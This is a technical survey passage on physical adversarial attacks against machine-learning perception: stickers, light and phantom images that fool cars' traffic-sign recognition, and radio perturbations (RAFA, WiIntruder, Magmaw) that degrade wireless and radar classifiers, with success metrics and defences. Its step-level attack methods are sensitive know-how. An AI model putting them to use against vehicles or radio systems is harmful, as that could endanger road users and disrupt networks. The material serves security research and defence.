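Suppose a car has 20 moments at which it could memorise a sign, and the attack's success at each moment is independent of the others. A hiding attack has to work at every moment, so one that works with probability 0.99 per moment succeeds over the whole approach with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. At 0.77 per moment, roughly SLAP's success rate against the detectors in its road test, that probability falls to 0.77²⁰, or about 0.005. A false-sign attack that works with probability 0.05 per moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, because it only has to work once.

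Real frames aren't independent. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a pattern that fools the model in one will usually fool it in the next. The table compares 20 independent moments with two other cases that have the same success rate per moment, to show how much this matters.

| Attack and success per moment | 20 independent moments | 5 independent groups of 4 identical moments | 20 identical moments |
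|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Hiding, 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| False sign, 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Linked errors therefore help an attacker who hides a sign and hurt one who fakes a sign. Uneven success along the road has the opposite effect. If the hiding attack succeeds at a rate of 0.99 in ten of the moments and 0.55 in the other ten, the average is still 0.77, but the probability of hiding the sign in all twenty falls from 0.005 to 0.002, assuming the moments are independent.

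### SysHA and SysAA

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for "appearing" attacks, which make a false sign appear:

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d / nvt)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − gᵢ)^(d / nvt)

The distance d is the farthest at which the model can detect the unaltered sign. The researchers divide d into n equal ranges and measure the share of frames in each range in which the attack works, fᵢ for hiding a sign and gᵢ for creating a false one. The car travels at speed v and needs at least time t to memorise a sign, so it has d / (vt) chances to do so, which the exponent divides equally among the ranges. The formulas treat these chances as independent, so the caution about linked errors applies here too.

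The researchers then calculated SysHA for the three sticker attacks in a white-box setting, using printed patterns filmed outdoors at up to 30 metres.

| Attack | Average success per frame | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 fell so far because its success varied widely with distance. It worked in almost every frame between 20 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would see the sign clearly. SIB still worked in 56.6% of frames at its weakest range, so it kept about half of its success.

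These percentages depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to memorise a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. The formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if t is one second and practically zero if t is 0.05 seconds. The published figures are averages over three speeds and 20 values of t between 0.05 and one second.

A slower car is harder to fool for the same reason. At 5 mph, the speed of the car-park tests, a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover those 30 metres, and the formula gives RP2 a near-zero chance of success even if memorising a sign takes a full second. The tests on real cars were therefore harder for the attacker than normal traffic would be.

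Which of two attacks ranks higher can also depend on the metric. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. In the white-box tests, the hiding version worked about three times as often per frame, but the appearing version worked more often over a whole approach, at 87.6% against 45.1%. When the researchers transferred both to six other models, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%.

### Errors that come too early or too late

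A car must detect a stop sign before it reaches its braking distance, and errors after that point may not matter. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, an earlier study from the same laboratory, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed attacks on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with object tracking, planning and braking. None of the five attacks made the car run a stop sign in any of ten runs at 25, 30 or 35 mph, though the most successful had a frame-level success rate of 71.2%.

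At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under the SIB attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it in time.

The figure of 71.2% for RP2 on the older detector YOLOv2 is also a poor measure of the attack's effect. Beyond 25 metres, YOLOv2 never found the sign, with or without stickers, and between 20 and 25 metres it never found the unaltered sign. Averaging the published detection rates in the same way gives a miss rate of 66% for the *unaltered* sign, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. SysHA avoids this mistake by starting at the distance where the model can detect the unaltered sign.

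When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and for how large the sign looks as the car approaches, the rate of stop-sign violations in the simulation rose by around 70 percentage points.

### Hiding a sign with light

The four-car study tested stickers in full daylight, not projections, so applying its results to SLAP is an inference. Memorization should affect stickers and projections in the same way, because it acts on the detector's output, whatever caused the error. An attacker would have to switch the projector on before the car first detects the sign, because after that the car would remember the sign.

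SLAP's near-perfect white-box rates in dim light could be high enough to meet this requirement, while its lower outdoor rates against detectors might not be, depending on how closely the errors are linked. The outdoor measurements also began only 18 metres from the sign. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so only the measurements taken between 18 and 15 metres bear on whether it would stop.

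The best evidence that light can hide a sign from a production car comes from an attack that uses no projector. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) stuck patches of retroreflective sheeting on signs. This material reflects light back towards its source, and road signs already use it to stay visible at night. The patches match the sign's colours by day but appear bright to the camera when the victim car's headlights hit them.

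The researchers drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign, each 20 times with the patch and 20 times without. The Toyota's recognition rate fell from 95% to 40%, and the Nissan's from 90% to 25%. In one example, the Toyota kept showing the previous limit of 50 km/h, and in another the Nissan displayed 60.

These results are hard to reconcile with errors that are independent from one second to the next. At the test speed of 5 km/h, the car takes 36 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign. If it can memorise a sign within one second at any point along the way, an overall success rate of 60% would require the attack to have at least a 98.6% chance of working in each second. It's more likely that the errors were strongly linked, or that the cars could read the sign only over a shorter stretch. Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute their success to the patch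 staying lit throughout the approach, which a hiding attack needs.

Ambient light also limits this attack, but less than it limits a projector. With a research detector, the attack on a stop sign succeeded in 41.5% of pictures at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux. On a speed-limit sign, it still worked in over 90% of pictures at 4,000 lux. The researchers also found that putting one polarising filter on the headlights and another on the camera stopped the attack on stop signs completely. The patch preserves the light's polarisation, so the camera's filter blocks its reflection, while the ordinary surface of the sign scatters the light and remains visible.

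The near-infrared display of Kühr and colleagues might also hide signs from cars, but their tests on classifiers don't settle that.

### Phantom signs

Projecting a false sign is a much easier way to attack a car with light. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected ordinary pictures of speed-limit signs to fool a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that shows signs and warnings to the driver but doesn't control the car. They didn't compute a perturbation or need any knowledge of the model. In one demonstration, a drone carried the projector through a city with a limit of 30 km/h, and the device reported a limit of 90 km/h.

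Showing a picture for a tenth of a second was enough to fool the device. The attack worked at every hour of the day, but best in the evening and at night. The device accepted signs in the wrong colours but rejected those of the wrong shape. It also accepted some speed limits that don't exist, reading 69 as 60 and 180 as 110.

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a follow-up by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, extended this to cars that brake by themselves. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system, and a phantom is a picture without depth that such a system treats as a real object. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped for a stop sign inserted into an advertisement on a digital billboard. According to a WIRED article that Ben Gurion University republished as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an image had to appear for 0.42 seconds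 to fool the Tesla reliably, and an eighth of a second to fool the Mobileye device. Shorter images sometimes fooled the Tesla too, and the researchers describe one stop triggered by a sign shown for 125 milliseconds.

A person who noticed a phantom would also see a stop sign, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The attack relies on the car reacting to something that a driver would miss or dismiss. Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot requires an attentive driver who is ready to take over. Charlie Miller, a security engineer at the robotaxi company Cruise, objected that lidar, which measures distances with laser light, would not be susceptible. His objection is strong for the projected pedestrian, which has no body for the laser to hit, but weaker for a sign on a billboard, because real signs are flat too. Nassi answered that a car that ignores everything its other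 sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents.

The researchers' own defence needs only the camera. Four small networks separately assess the object's light, context, surface and depth, and their combined score determines whether it is classified as real. In their tests, the defence detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

### Pictures that only a car reads as signs

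*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method designed to produce false signs that people wouldn't recognise as signs. It steers an image generator towards pictures that resemble logos or street art but a detector labels as a chosen sign. An attacker could print such a picture on a poster, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

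The researchers drove two production cars past these pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times per set-up. In 97% of drives, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign. The researchers knew about spatial memorization, so they moved the car away after every drive to clear its memory. The contrast with the sticker study fits the prediction that making a car see a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. However, DiffSign also transferred unusually well between research models, so memorization may not fully explain the difference.

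The disguise was only partly successful. Of 121 people who judged the pictures, 21% thought they saw a real sign, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a false stop sign would stop a simulated car. DiffSign stopped it in all ten runs, while SIB and two versions of another earlier attack never did. In their physical tests, a detector recognised the DiffSign picture from as far as 30 metres but SIB's from only about 15, which they consider too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but the car will brake only if the detection comes early enough.

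## What the radio channel does to a perturbation

If a radio perturbation's phase is off by 180 degrees at the receiver, the perturbation arrives with its sign flipped. The same transmission can therefore push a model towards an error in one packet and away from it in the next. Projected light can't be inverted this way because, at a fixed exposure, it can't darken a pixel.

### What arrives at the receiver

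Suppose a client, such as a phone, sends a Wi-Fi packet to a base station that feeds the CSI to a model. The training symbols in the packet's preamble are public, so a nearby attacker with a separate transmitter can multiply each of them by a chosen complex number, v(n) for subcarrier n, and transmit the products at the same time as the client. When the base station divides the received signal by the known symbols, it gets the client's CSI plus a perturbation r(n). *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the WiIntruder attack in these terms.

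The perturbation r(n) differs from the v(n) that the attacker sent, and this difference is the signal distortion. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, put it into one formula for their attack RAFA (Radio Frequency Attack). In slightly different notation, it is

r(n) = v(n) · h(n) · e^(iφ) · e^(−2πi · f(n) · τ) + g(n)

Multiplying a complex number by e^(iφ) turns it by the angle φ and leaves its amplitude alone.

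| Term | Cause | Effect on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| h(n) | Distance, walls and reflections between attacker and receiver | Changes amplitude and phase, differently on each subcarrier |
| e^(iφ) | The attacker's and the client's oscillators run at slightly different frequencies | Turns all subcarriers by the same angle φ |
| e^(−2πi · f(n) · τ) | The attacker's signal arrives τ seconds later than the client's | Turns each subcarrier by an angle that grows with its frequency f(n) |
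| g(n) | Noise | Adds a random error |

### The attacker's channel

A radio signal usually reaches a receiver along several paths, some direct and some reflected. Each path weakens and delays the signal, and the delay shifts its phase by an amount that depends on the frequency. The channel h(n) is the sum of the effects of all these paths.

If two equally strong paths differ in length by 7.5 metres, the copy on the longer path arrives 25 nanoseconds later. This delay changes the phase difference between the copies by half a turn from the bottom of a 20 MHz channel to the top. If the copies are in phase at the bottom, the perturbation arrives with twice the amplitude of a single path on the lowest subcarriers and almost none on the highest, even if the attacker spread it evenly across the channel.

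Small movements of the attacker's antenna also change the perturbation that reaches the receiver. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so moving the antenna 3 centimetres towards the receiver along a direct path reverses the perturbation's sign on every subcarrier.

### A delay of 50 nanoseconds

In a 20 MHz channel with 64 subcarriers, the subcarriers are 312.5 kHz apart and the receiver samples every 50 nanoseconds. Two subcarriers 32 apart differ by 10 MHz, and a 10 MHz wave completes half a cycle in 50 nanoseconds. If the perturbation arrives one sample late, its phase on one of these subcarriers shifts by half a cycle relative to the other. An attacker who meant to push both in the same direction now pushes them in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel if the model gives both subcarriers the same weight.

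A delay of one sample rotates neighbouring subcarriers by only 5.6 degrees relative to each other, so patterns that span the whole channel are distorted first. Each further sample of delay adds another 5.6 degrees. With a delay of two samples, subcarriers 16 apart have opposite signs.

Radio waves travel 15 metres in 50 nanoseconds, the length of one sample, so the difference in path length within a room usually misaligns the perturbation by less than a sample. The attacker's main difficulty is starting on time, because a transmitter that reacts to the client's packet one microsecond late is 20 samples behind.

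### An offset of 5 kilohertz

No two oscillators run at exactly the same frequency. At 5 GHz, a difference of one part in a million is 5 kHz. The receiver can correct for its offset from the client, but the attacker's transmitter has a different offset, and the difference between the two offsets remains in the perturbation.

At a frequency offset of 5 kHz, the perturbation's phase rotates 5,000 full turns a second relative to the client's signal, or half a turn every 0.1 milliseconds. A perturbation that arrives exactly as planned therefore has the opposite sign 0.1 milliseconds later.

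The perturbation turns by less than 6 degrees during a training symbol, which lasts 3.2 microseconds (one divided by the subcarrier spacing), so the rotation hardly matters within a single CSI measurement. It matters a great deal between packets. An attacker could try to measure the offset and correct for it, but an error of just 100 Hz would add up to half a turn after 5 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues therefore treat φ as a random angle, with every value from 0 to 360 degrees equally likely.

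### Why a random phase is worse than weak light

A simplified calculation illustrates how much a random phase can reduce a perturbation's effect. It assumes that the perturbation is small enough for the loss to change in proportion to it, as in the linear classifier for stop signs. On each subcarrier, the model's gradient has one slope for the I value and one for the Q value, which together form an arrow. The loss rises fastest when the perturbation points along this arrow. If the attacker achieves this on every subcarrier, the loss rises by a total of A.

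Now turn the whole perturbation by φ. Each subcarrier's contribution shrinks by the factor cos φ, so the total becomes

change in loss ≈ A · cos φ

The effect is A when φ is 0, zero at a quarter-turn, and −A at a half-turn, where the perturbation makes the model more confident in the right answer. The average effect over all angles is zero.

For projected light, the corresponding factor is a gain that can't be negative. If ambient light or distance reduces the pattern's contrast to a third, the effect falls from A to A/3 but keeps its sign, as long as the exposure stays fixed. The projector attacker can compensate with a brighter lamp. More power doesn't help the radio attacker in this calculation, because it increases the harmful and helpful effects equally.

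This is only an illustration, and real attacks can avoid the limit it describes in several ways. The attacker needs to cause errors, which is possible without raising the average loss. If the model errs whenever the loss rises by more than A/2, it errs at every φ within 60 degrees of the planned phase, which covers a third of all packets.

The loss of a deep network also curves. Suppose it changes by s + 0.5s², where s is cos φ. Over all phases, the first term still averages to zero, but the second averages to 0.25 because s² is positive even when s is negative. An optimiser that samples many random phases can search for perturbations that exploit this curvature.

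Preprocessing can also add curvature. If the client's signal has an amplitude of 1 on some subcarrier and the perturbation has an amplitude of 0.2, the received power is 1.04 + 0.4 · cos φ, where φ is the phase difference between them. Averaging the power over many packets removes the 0.4 · cos φ term but keeps the 0.04 added by the perturbation, and the attacker can choose which subcarriers receive it. Averaging the complex values instead, after aligning the client's phase, would remove nearly all of the perturbation.

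Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, showed in simulation that attacks can survive a random common phase. They trained a network to generate many universal perturbations and rotated each one by a random angle during training. The attack lowered the accuracy of one target, a classifier that recognises eleven types of modulation, from 0.69 to 0.23, even though the receiver tried to subtract an estimate of the perturbation. A single fixed perturbation lowered it only to 0.67, because a receiver can estimate a fixed signal from known symbols and remove it. The simulations covered the common phase φ but not the delay τ, which changes the phases of the subcarriers relative to each other.

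### An input that the attacker can't measure

The attacker also doesn't know the client's CSI, to which the perturbation is added. The CSI depends on the signal paths between the client and the base station, and an antenna anywhere else measures different paths.

The channel also makes it harder to transfer an attack from a substitute model to the radio's own model. In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated a radio that listens for other transmissions and sends only when the channel seems free. The attacker wants it to mistake a real signal for noise. To build the substitute, the attacker records the same transmissions at its own position and labels them by watching when the radio sends. The two models therefore learn from differently distorted versions of the same signals, which severely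 limited the attack in the simulations.

A universal perturbation works without knowledge of each input, but it is weaker than one made for a specific input. The attacker still has to align it in time with the input.

### Bad timing in a radar test

The clearest measurement of how much bad timing weakens an attack comes from *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (Guesmi and Alouani, 2022). The target is an ultra-wideband radar, which sends pulses lasting a few nanoseconds and records their echoes. A small neural network uses 660 samples per echo to distinguish cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams, and it classified 99.3% of 294 test signals correctly.

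Guesmi and Alouani used PGD to compute a separate perturbation for each signal, with a small budget of 0.002. The network misclassified 87% of the signals when the perturbations were perfectly aligned with them. Shifting each perturbation in time by a random amount reduced the rate to 1%, close to the network's 0.7% error rate on unaltered signals.

Universal perturbations needed a much larger budget but were less sensitive to timing errors. At a budget of 0.05, random shifts made them 36% less effective. Their lower sensitivity makes sense because they can't rely on details at particular samples of one echo, as a perturbation computed for that echo does.

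To handle random timing, Guesmi and Alouani used a method similar to EOT. They optimised a universal perturbation over random shifts, treating it as a loop that the attacker transmits continuously. At a budget of 0.05, its success rate was 30% higher than that of the ordinary universal perturbation under the same random timing. But they didn't model the attacker's channel, and they report that their attack fails without a direct line of sight to the radar.

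### Simulations with a channel

The earliest attacks on radio classifiers also left out h(n), adding the perturbation directly to the received signal as if the attacker's antenna were inside the receiver. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated such perturbations over a realistic path with fading and obstacles. At low power, they barely reduced the modulation classifier's accuracy.

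Dividing the perturbation by the channel works poorly when the attacker's power is limited. With this correction, if h(n) halves the amplitude, the attacker sends twice as much so that the planned perturbation arrives. Suppose the channel passes the full amplitude on one subcarrier and a tenth of it on another, the model is equally sensitive to both, and the attacker's total power is 2. To make equal amplitudes arrive, the attacker has to send ten times the amplitude on the weak subcarrier, which uses almost all the power. Only 0.14 arrives on each, or 0.28 in total.

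In simulations by Kim and colleagues, multiplying the perturbation by the channel's complex conjugate, which undoes the rotation, clearly worked better than dividing by the channel. With multiplication, the attacker sends ten times less on the weak subcarrier than on the strong one. In the example, 1.41 arrives on the strong subcarrier and 0.01 on the weak one. The total is five times as large as with division, although the perturbation no longer has its planned shape.

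They also found that a perturbation computed for one receiver's channel had no effect on a second receiver elsewhere. To fool both with one transmission, the attacker had to include both channels in the optimisation. Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the input. A universal perturbation computed with the exact channel did more damage than attacks that used the exact input but knew only the typical range of channels.

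These results established that the channel matters, but they all assume that the perturbation arrives in sync with the client's signal. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 earlier attacks, mostly on communication systems that use neural networks as transmitter and receiver, and counts only four that modelled the attacker's channel. Its own simulation includes a channel that changes as the target moves, but it still assumes the attackers are synchronised with everyone else.

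### RAFA's targets and attacker

RAFA was the first of these attacks to deal with the channel, the offset and the delay together on real radios. Liu and colleagues chose two targets. One is FIRE, a neural network that predicts the channel from a base station to a phone. Its input is the channel in the other direction, which the base station can measure itself but which in many networks uses a different frequency. A base station with several antennas needs to know the channel to the phone so that it can adjust the phase on each antenna to make the waves add up where the phone is. The phone could measure that channel and report the result, but this takes up airtime.

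The other target, DLoc, works out where a client is inside a building. It uses the CSI from four routers with four antennas each.

The attacker has one antenna and no contact with the client or the base station. It doesn't know where they are or when the client will transmit, but it knows the preprocessing steps and has samples similar to the training data. In the main experiments, it also has the model's parameters.

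Having only one antenna limits the attacker. A base station with four antennas measures four complex numbers per subcarrier, and the attacker can influence them only through one number, v(n). The attacker can't adjust the four measurements independently, because the room determines how v(n) reaches each antenna.

### Measuring the channel by listening

The attacker can't measure h(n) directly, because only the base station receives the attacker's signal. RAFA instead relies on reciprocity, the principle that radio waves take the same paths in both directions. If a signal from the base station reaches the attacker on some subcarrier at a fifth of its amplitude and a quarter-turn late, a signal from the attacker reaches the base station with the same changes.

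Wi-Fi base stations regularly broadcast beacons to announce themselves. The attacker listens to these, estimates the channel as any client would, and uses the result for h(n). The base station's transmitter is stronger than the attacker's, so the attacker has to correct the estimate for the difference in power, which can be found from public filings and data sheets. The two devices' circuits also differ in phase and timing, but this does no harm if the perturbation already works with any common phase and any delay.

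The estimate is useful because φ and τ can't reproduce most of a channel's effects. They can only rotate the phase of all subcarriers equally or by an amount that changes steadily from one subcarrier to the next. The attacker uses the beacons to learn the differences in strength between subcarriers and the irregular phase changes that reflections cause.

### Computing the perturbation

RAFA combines a universal perturbation with a form of EOT. It keeps h(n) at its measured value and averages over everything the attacker can't know:

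1. Take a batch of recorded client channels.
2. Draw several random sets of φ, τ and noise. (The attack on FIRE used ten.)
3. Pass the perturbation through the formula for each set, add the result to every channel in the batch, and run the preprocessing and the model.
4. Average the loss over all these cases and move v along the gradient.
5. Project v back into the budget, as in PGD.

The attack repeats this over many batches so that v works for clients in many places. Some preprocessing steps, such as picking the largest value, have no usable gradient, so Liu and colleagues replaced them with smooth approximations.

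The attacker transmits copies of the perturbation one after another, so the transmission does not have to start at a precise time. Whenever the client's preamble arrives, it overlaps with some part of the sequence, and a late start only shifts the pattern circularly. The formula represents this shift as τ.

Computing each perturbation took 13 seconds on average on a cheap graphics card, and about 30 seconds with the settings used against FIRE over the air. The attacker's channel has to stay roughly the same during that time. Since moving a few centimetres can reverse a perturbation at 5 GHz, the attack suits a stationary attacker in a quiet room much better than one in a moving car.

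### FIRE over the air

For the test on FIRE, Liu and colleagues used a commercial router with four antennas as the base station, in a 10 by 7 metre lab full of metal cupboards and other reflectors. They placed the client at 16 positions and kept the attacker in one spot. At each position they ran five rounds, each with ten seconds of RAFA, ten of an ordinary universal perturbation and ten of Gaussian noise, and collected 8,000 channel estimates per method. No value of the perturbation could exceed 20% of the client's average channel amplitude.

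The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of FIRE's predictions measures their quality by comparing the power of the true channel with the power of the prediction error. Without an attack, the SNR was 17.8 dB, or about 60 to 1. RAFA lowered it by 4.06 dB, to about 24 to 1. In the worst tenth of cases, the loss was at least 7.15 dB.

The table also includes the results for DLoc, which come from a simulation.

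| Measure | RAFA | Ordinary universal perturbation | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE: loss of SNR | 4.06 dB | about 1.8 dB | about 1.9 dB |
| FIRE: loss of data rate | 26.85% | 14.49% | 13.09% |
| DLoc: added error | 0.71 m | 0.02 m | 0.08 m |

The ordinary universal perturbation did no better than noise on two of the three measures, and barely better on the third. Its designer knows the model's weaknesses exactly, but this knowledge gives almost no advantage after the signal has crossed the room.

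The paper reports some of its figures inconsistently. The table follows the results section, where RAFA's loss on FIRE is 2.21 times the loss from the ordinary perturbation and 2.14 times the loss from noise. That puts the loss from noise at 1.9 dB, but the introduction gives 2.1 dB. For DLoc, the introduction attributes an increase of 2 centimetres to noise, while the results section attributes it to the ordinary universal perturbation and gives 8 centimetres for noise. The paper also calls RAFA's 4.06 dB loss an average in the text and a median in a caption. These discrepancies do not change RAFA's ranking.

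More seriously, the comparison may not have been fair. The budget caps the largest value on any subcarrier, not the total power, so the three signals may have differed in power. Some of RAFA's lead over noise could come from that difference.

### DLoc in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested their attack on DLoc using recordings published by its developers rather than over the air, because training DLoc requires a robot that maps the building while it records the channels. For each trial, they used one recorded channel as the attacker's channel, passed the perturbation through it with random offsets and delays, and added the result to another recording. The offsets and the room's reflections were therefore realistic.

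The attack raised DLoc's median error of 1.04 metres by 0.71 metres, and in 30% of cases it added more than a metre. It needed a budget of 50%, at which the perturbation had about half the client's power on average. For FIRE, the budget was 20% and the perturbation averaged less than 5% of the client's power. Against DLoc, the attacker used one antenna to influence sixteen, spread over four places.

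### What the channel and the timing contributed

Liu and colleagues repeated both attacks with parts of the formula left out of the optimisation. On FIRE, leaving out the attacker's channel weakened the attack by 59.5%. If that percentage applies to the 4.06 dB, about 1.6 dB remained, slightly less than random noise achieved. Leaving out the random phases and delays weakened the attack by only 7.5%.

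On DLoc, the random phases and delays mattered most. Without them, the attack was 73.4% weaker, which would leave less than 20 centimetres of added error. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the four routers, since bad timing does more damage when a signal has to reach several receivers at once.

They suggest that timing mattered so little on FIRE because its preprocessing already corrects for offsets and delays. That can't be the whole reason, because the preprocessing acts on the sum of the two signals and so can't undo a rotation of one relative to the other. Recorded channels also differ in phase from packet to packet, so an optimisation that adds the same perturbation to thousands of them covers many relative phases even if nobody adds random ones. This may have provided most of the benefit.

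Liu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the input. This attacker sees each client channel and computes a separate perturbation for it, with the random phases and delays still applied. At a budget of 30%, this attack lowered FIRE's SNR by 10.97 dB, compared with 7.77 dB for RAFA. Not knowing the input therefore reduced the effect by a little under a third, much less than ignoring the channel did.

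Not knowing the model weakened the attack even less. Perturbations computed on a substitute network with a different architecture caused a loss of 5.7 dB at a budget of 25%, only 0.5 dB less than those computed on the real network. However, the substitute was trained on data recorded in the same lab, so this test avoided the mismatch that Kim's team had found between what an attacker receives and what the target receives.

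### Training FIRE to resist

Liu and colleagues also tried adversarial training. For each batch of training data, they computed five perturbations with a budget of 10% and added them to the whole batch. These perturbations were stronger than RAFA's for their size because the defender can see the channels in the batch. Training took about 125 minutes instead of 5.

They then attacked both versions with a budget of 30%. The original network's SNR fell from 17.79 to 10.16 dB, while the hardened one still reached 14.09 dB. The defence recovered about half of the loss, against perturbations three times as large as those it had trained on. The paper doesn't give the hardened network's SNR without an attack, so we don't know how much the defence itself lowers SNR, if at all. The paper describes the defence as making it harder for RAFA to *find* successful perturbations, which suggests that the attacker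 computed new ones for the hardened network. That would make this a better test than the one with SLAP's old patterns.

### Attacks that don't measure the channel

RAFA must receive the base station's signal, and it perturbs only the preamble, whose contents are public. Later attacks dropped one or both of these constraints.

Cao and colleagues attacked Wi-Fi sensing with WiIntruder, which uses neither the client's timing nor any measurement of the channel. They estimated how far distortion can shift a perturbation's amplitude and phase, then searched for a perturbation that tolerates such shifts. They report that it lowered accuracy by 79.6% in activity recognition, 78.4% in localisation, 68.3% in user authentication and 65.2% in breath monitoring.

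*Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) attacks the data that follow the preamble. Its targets are neural networks that turn pictures, video, speech or text directly into radio symbols and back. The attacker can't know these symbols in advance, so the researchers trained a generator of universal perturbations on substitute models for all four kinds of data, with random time shifts and phase rotations. In tests with software-defined radios, which let a computer generate the signal, the quality of transmitted pictures fell by up to 8.04 dB. A drop of that size means that the average squared error per pixel grew more than sixfold.

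These results are consistent with RAFA's finding that the channel was essential on FIRE. That experiment removed the channel from the optimisation and put nothing in its place, so it measured how much weaker the attack becomes when it ignores the channel. An attacker who trains over many possible channels still takes the channel into account, but gives up some attack strength.

An attacker who controls the client's packets can avoid most of the distortion. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (2024) presents an attack that alters the packet preambles to change the CSI. If the altered preamble leaves the same antenna as the rest of the packet, it has the same oscillator, start time and channel. If the attacker multiplies the training symbol on one subcarrier by 1.1, the receiver's estimate for that subcarrier is 10% too high,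 wherever the client stands. The difficulty is gaining control of the transmitter, which an attacker with a separate radio doesn't need.

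## Rules that a wireless perturbation must obey

An attacker who controls the client's transmitter avoids most of the distortion, but still can't multiply the training symbols by arbitrary numbers. If the attacker multiplies one by 0.05, it arrives at a twentieth of its usual amplitude while the noise stays the same. This makes the receiver's channel estimate for that subcarrier unreliable, along with the data it recovers using that estimate. If this happens on enough subcarriers, the receiver discards the packet and may never pass the altered CSI to the model.

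This is an example of a domain constraint, a rule that an input must satisfy to be possible, valid or unsuspicious in its field. Such rules also exist outside radio. For example, a classifier of internet traffic might take a connection's protocol and its number of TCP flags as inputs. UDP has no TCP flags, so a record that combines UDP with three of them describes traffic that can't exist, although anyone can type those values into a file.

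Signal distortion changes what the attacker has sent. A constraint rules out some signals altogether, because the attacker can't send them, because the receiver won't accept them, or because someone would notice. If v is the signal sent, D the distortion and x the input without an attack, the attacker's problem is

maximise L(f(x + D(v)), y) over v, subject to v ∈ S and x + D(v) ∈ A

S contains the signals the attacker can send, and A contains the inputs that the receiver and its operator will accept. In the problem-space framework, S corresponds to the available transformations and A mostly to plausibility. A better channel estimate helps the attacker cope with D but doesn't enlarge S or A. More power enlarges S but may push the input outside A.

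### Power budgets and jamming

Anyone with a strong enough transmitter can jam a radio link by drowning out the other signals. Jamming requires no knowledge of any model, but the operator will probably notice and respond. Overshadowing attacks, which replace parts of a signal with the attacker's own, need about half to twice the power of the genuine signal, according to Chang and colleagues. An adversarial attack must use much less power to be worth choosing over jamming.

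The usual measure of a perturbation's strength is the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which compares its power with the genuine signal's power at the receiver. Chang and colleagues kept the PSR of their attack, Magmaw, between −20 and −10 dB, which is 1% to 10% of the genuine signal's power, or 10% to 32% of its amplitude. They chose this range so that the victim would mistake the perturbation for ordinary noise, but whether that works depends on how noisy the link is. If the noise on a good link has 1% of the signal's power, a perturbation at −10 dB has ten times the noise's power.

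The attacker also controls the power sent but not the power that arrives. A path that reduces the amplitude to a tenth reduces the power to a hundredth, or by 20 dB. An attacker who doesn't know the path can't tell whether a perturbation will arrive at −10 dB, where it might be noticed, or at −30 dB, where it might do nothing.

### Staying inside the channel

Radio rules limit how much power a transmitter may emit outside its assigned channel, and receivers filter out most of what lies beyond it. Both affect attacks on models that read raw I and Q samples. If a receiver samples eight times as much bandwidth as the signal occupies, a perturbation that spreads its energy evenly across the sampled bandwidth puts seven eighths of that energy outside the signal's band. Random-looking changes to every sample tend to do this. A filter will remove the out-of-band energy, and anyone monitoring the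 spectrum may see it.

Adesina and colleagues mention attacks that preserve both the signal's spectral shape and its error rate. This limits the attacker to slower changes from one sample to the next. Even an attacker who ignores the law gains nothing by transmitting out of band, because a filter removes that part of the signal.

### Keeping the packet readable

Some attackers need the receiver to keep decoding the data, so their perturbations must keep the bit error rate (the share of bits the receiver gets wrong) low. Even a low rate can ruin long packets. If 1% of bits are wrong at random, a 1,000-bit packet arrives intact about once in 23,000 attempts.

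Error correction relaxes this limit. In the simplest scheme, the transmitter sends every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote. A bit is then wrong only if at least two of its copies are wrong. This happens in 0.03% of cases, so 74% of the packets arrive intact. Real codes are far more efficient, and they also let the attacker flip some bits without losing the packet. Error correction doesn't protect a classifier that works on the signal before the receiver corrects the bits. Adesina and colleagues count error correction among the features that set wireless attacks apart, since it can reduce an attack's effect while communication continues.

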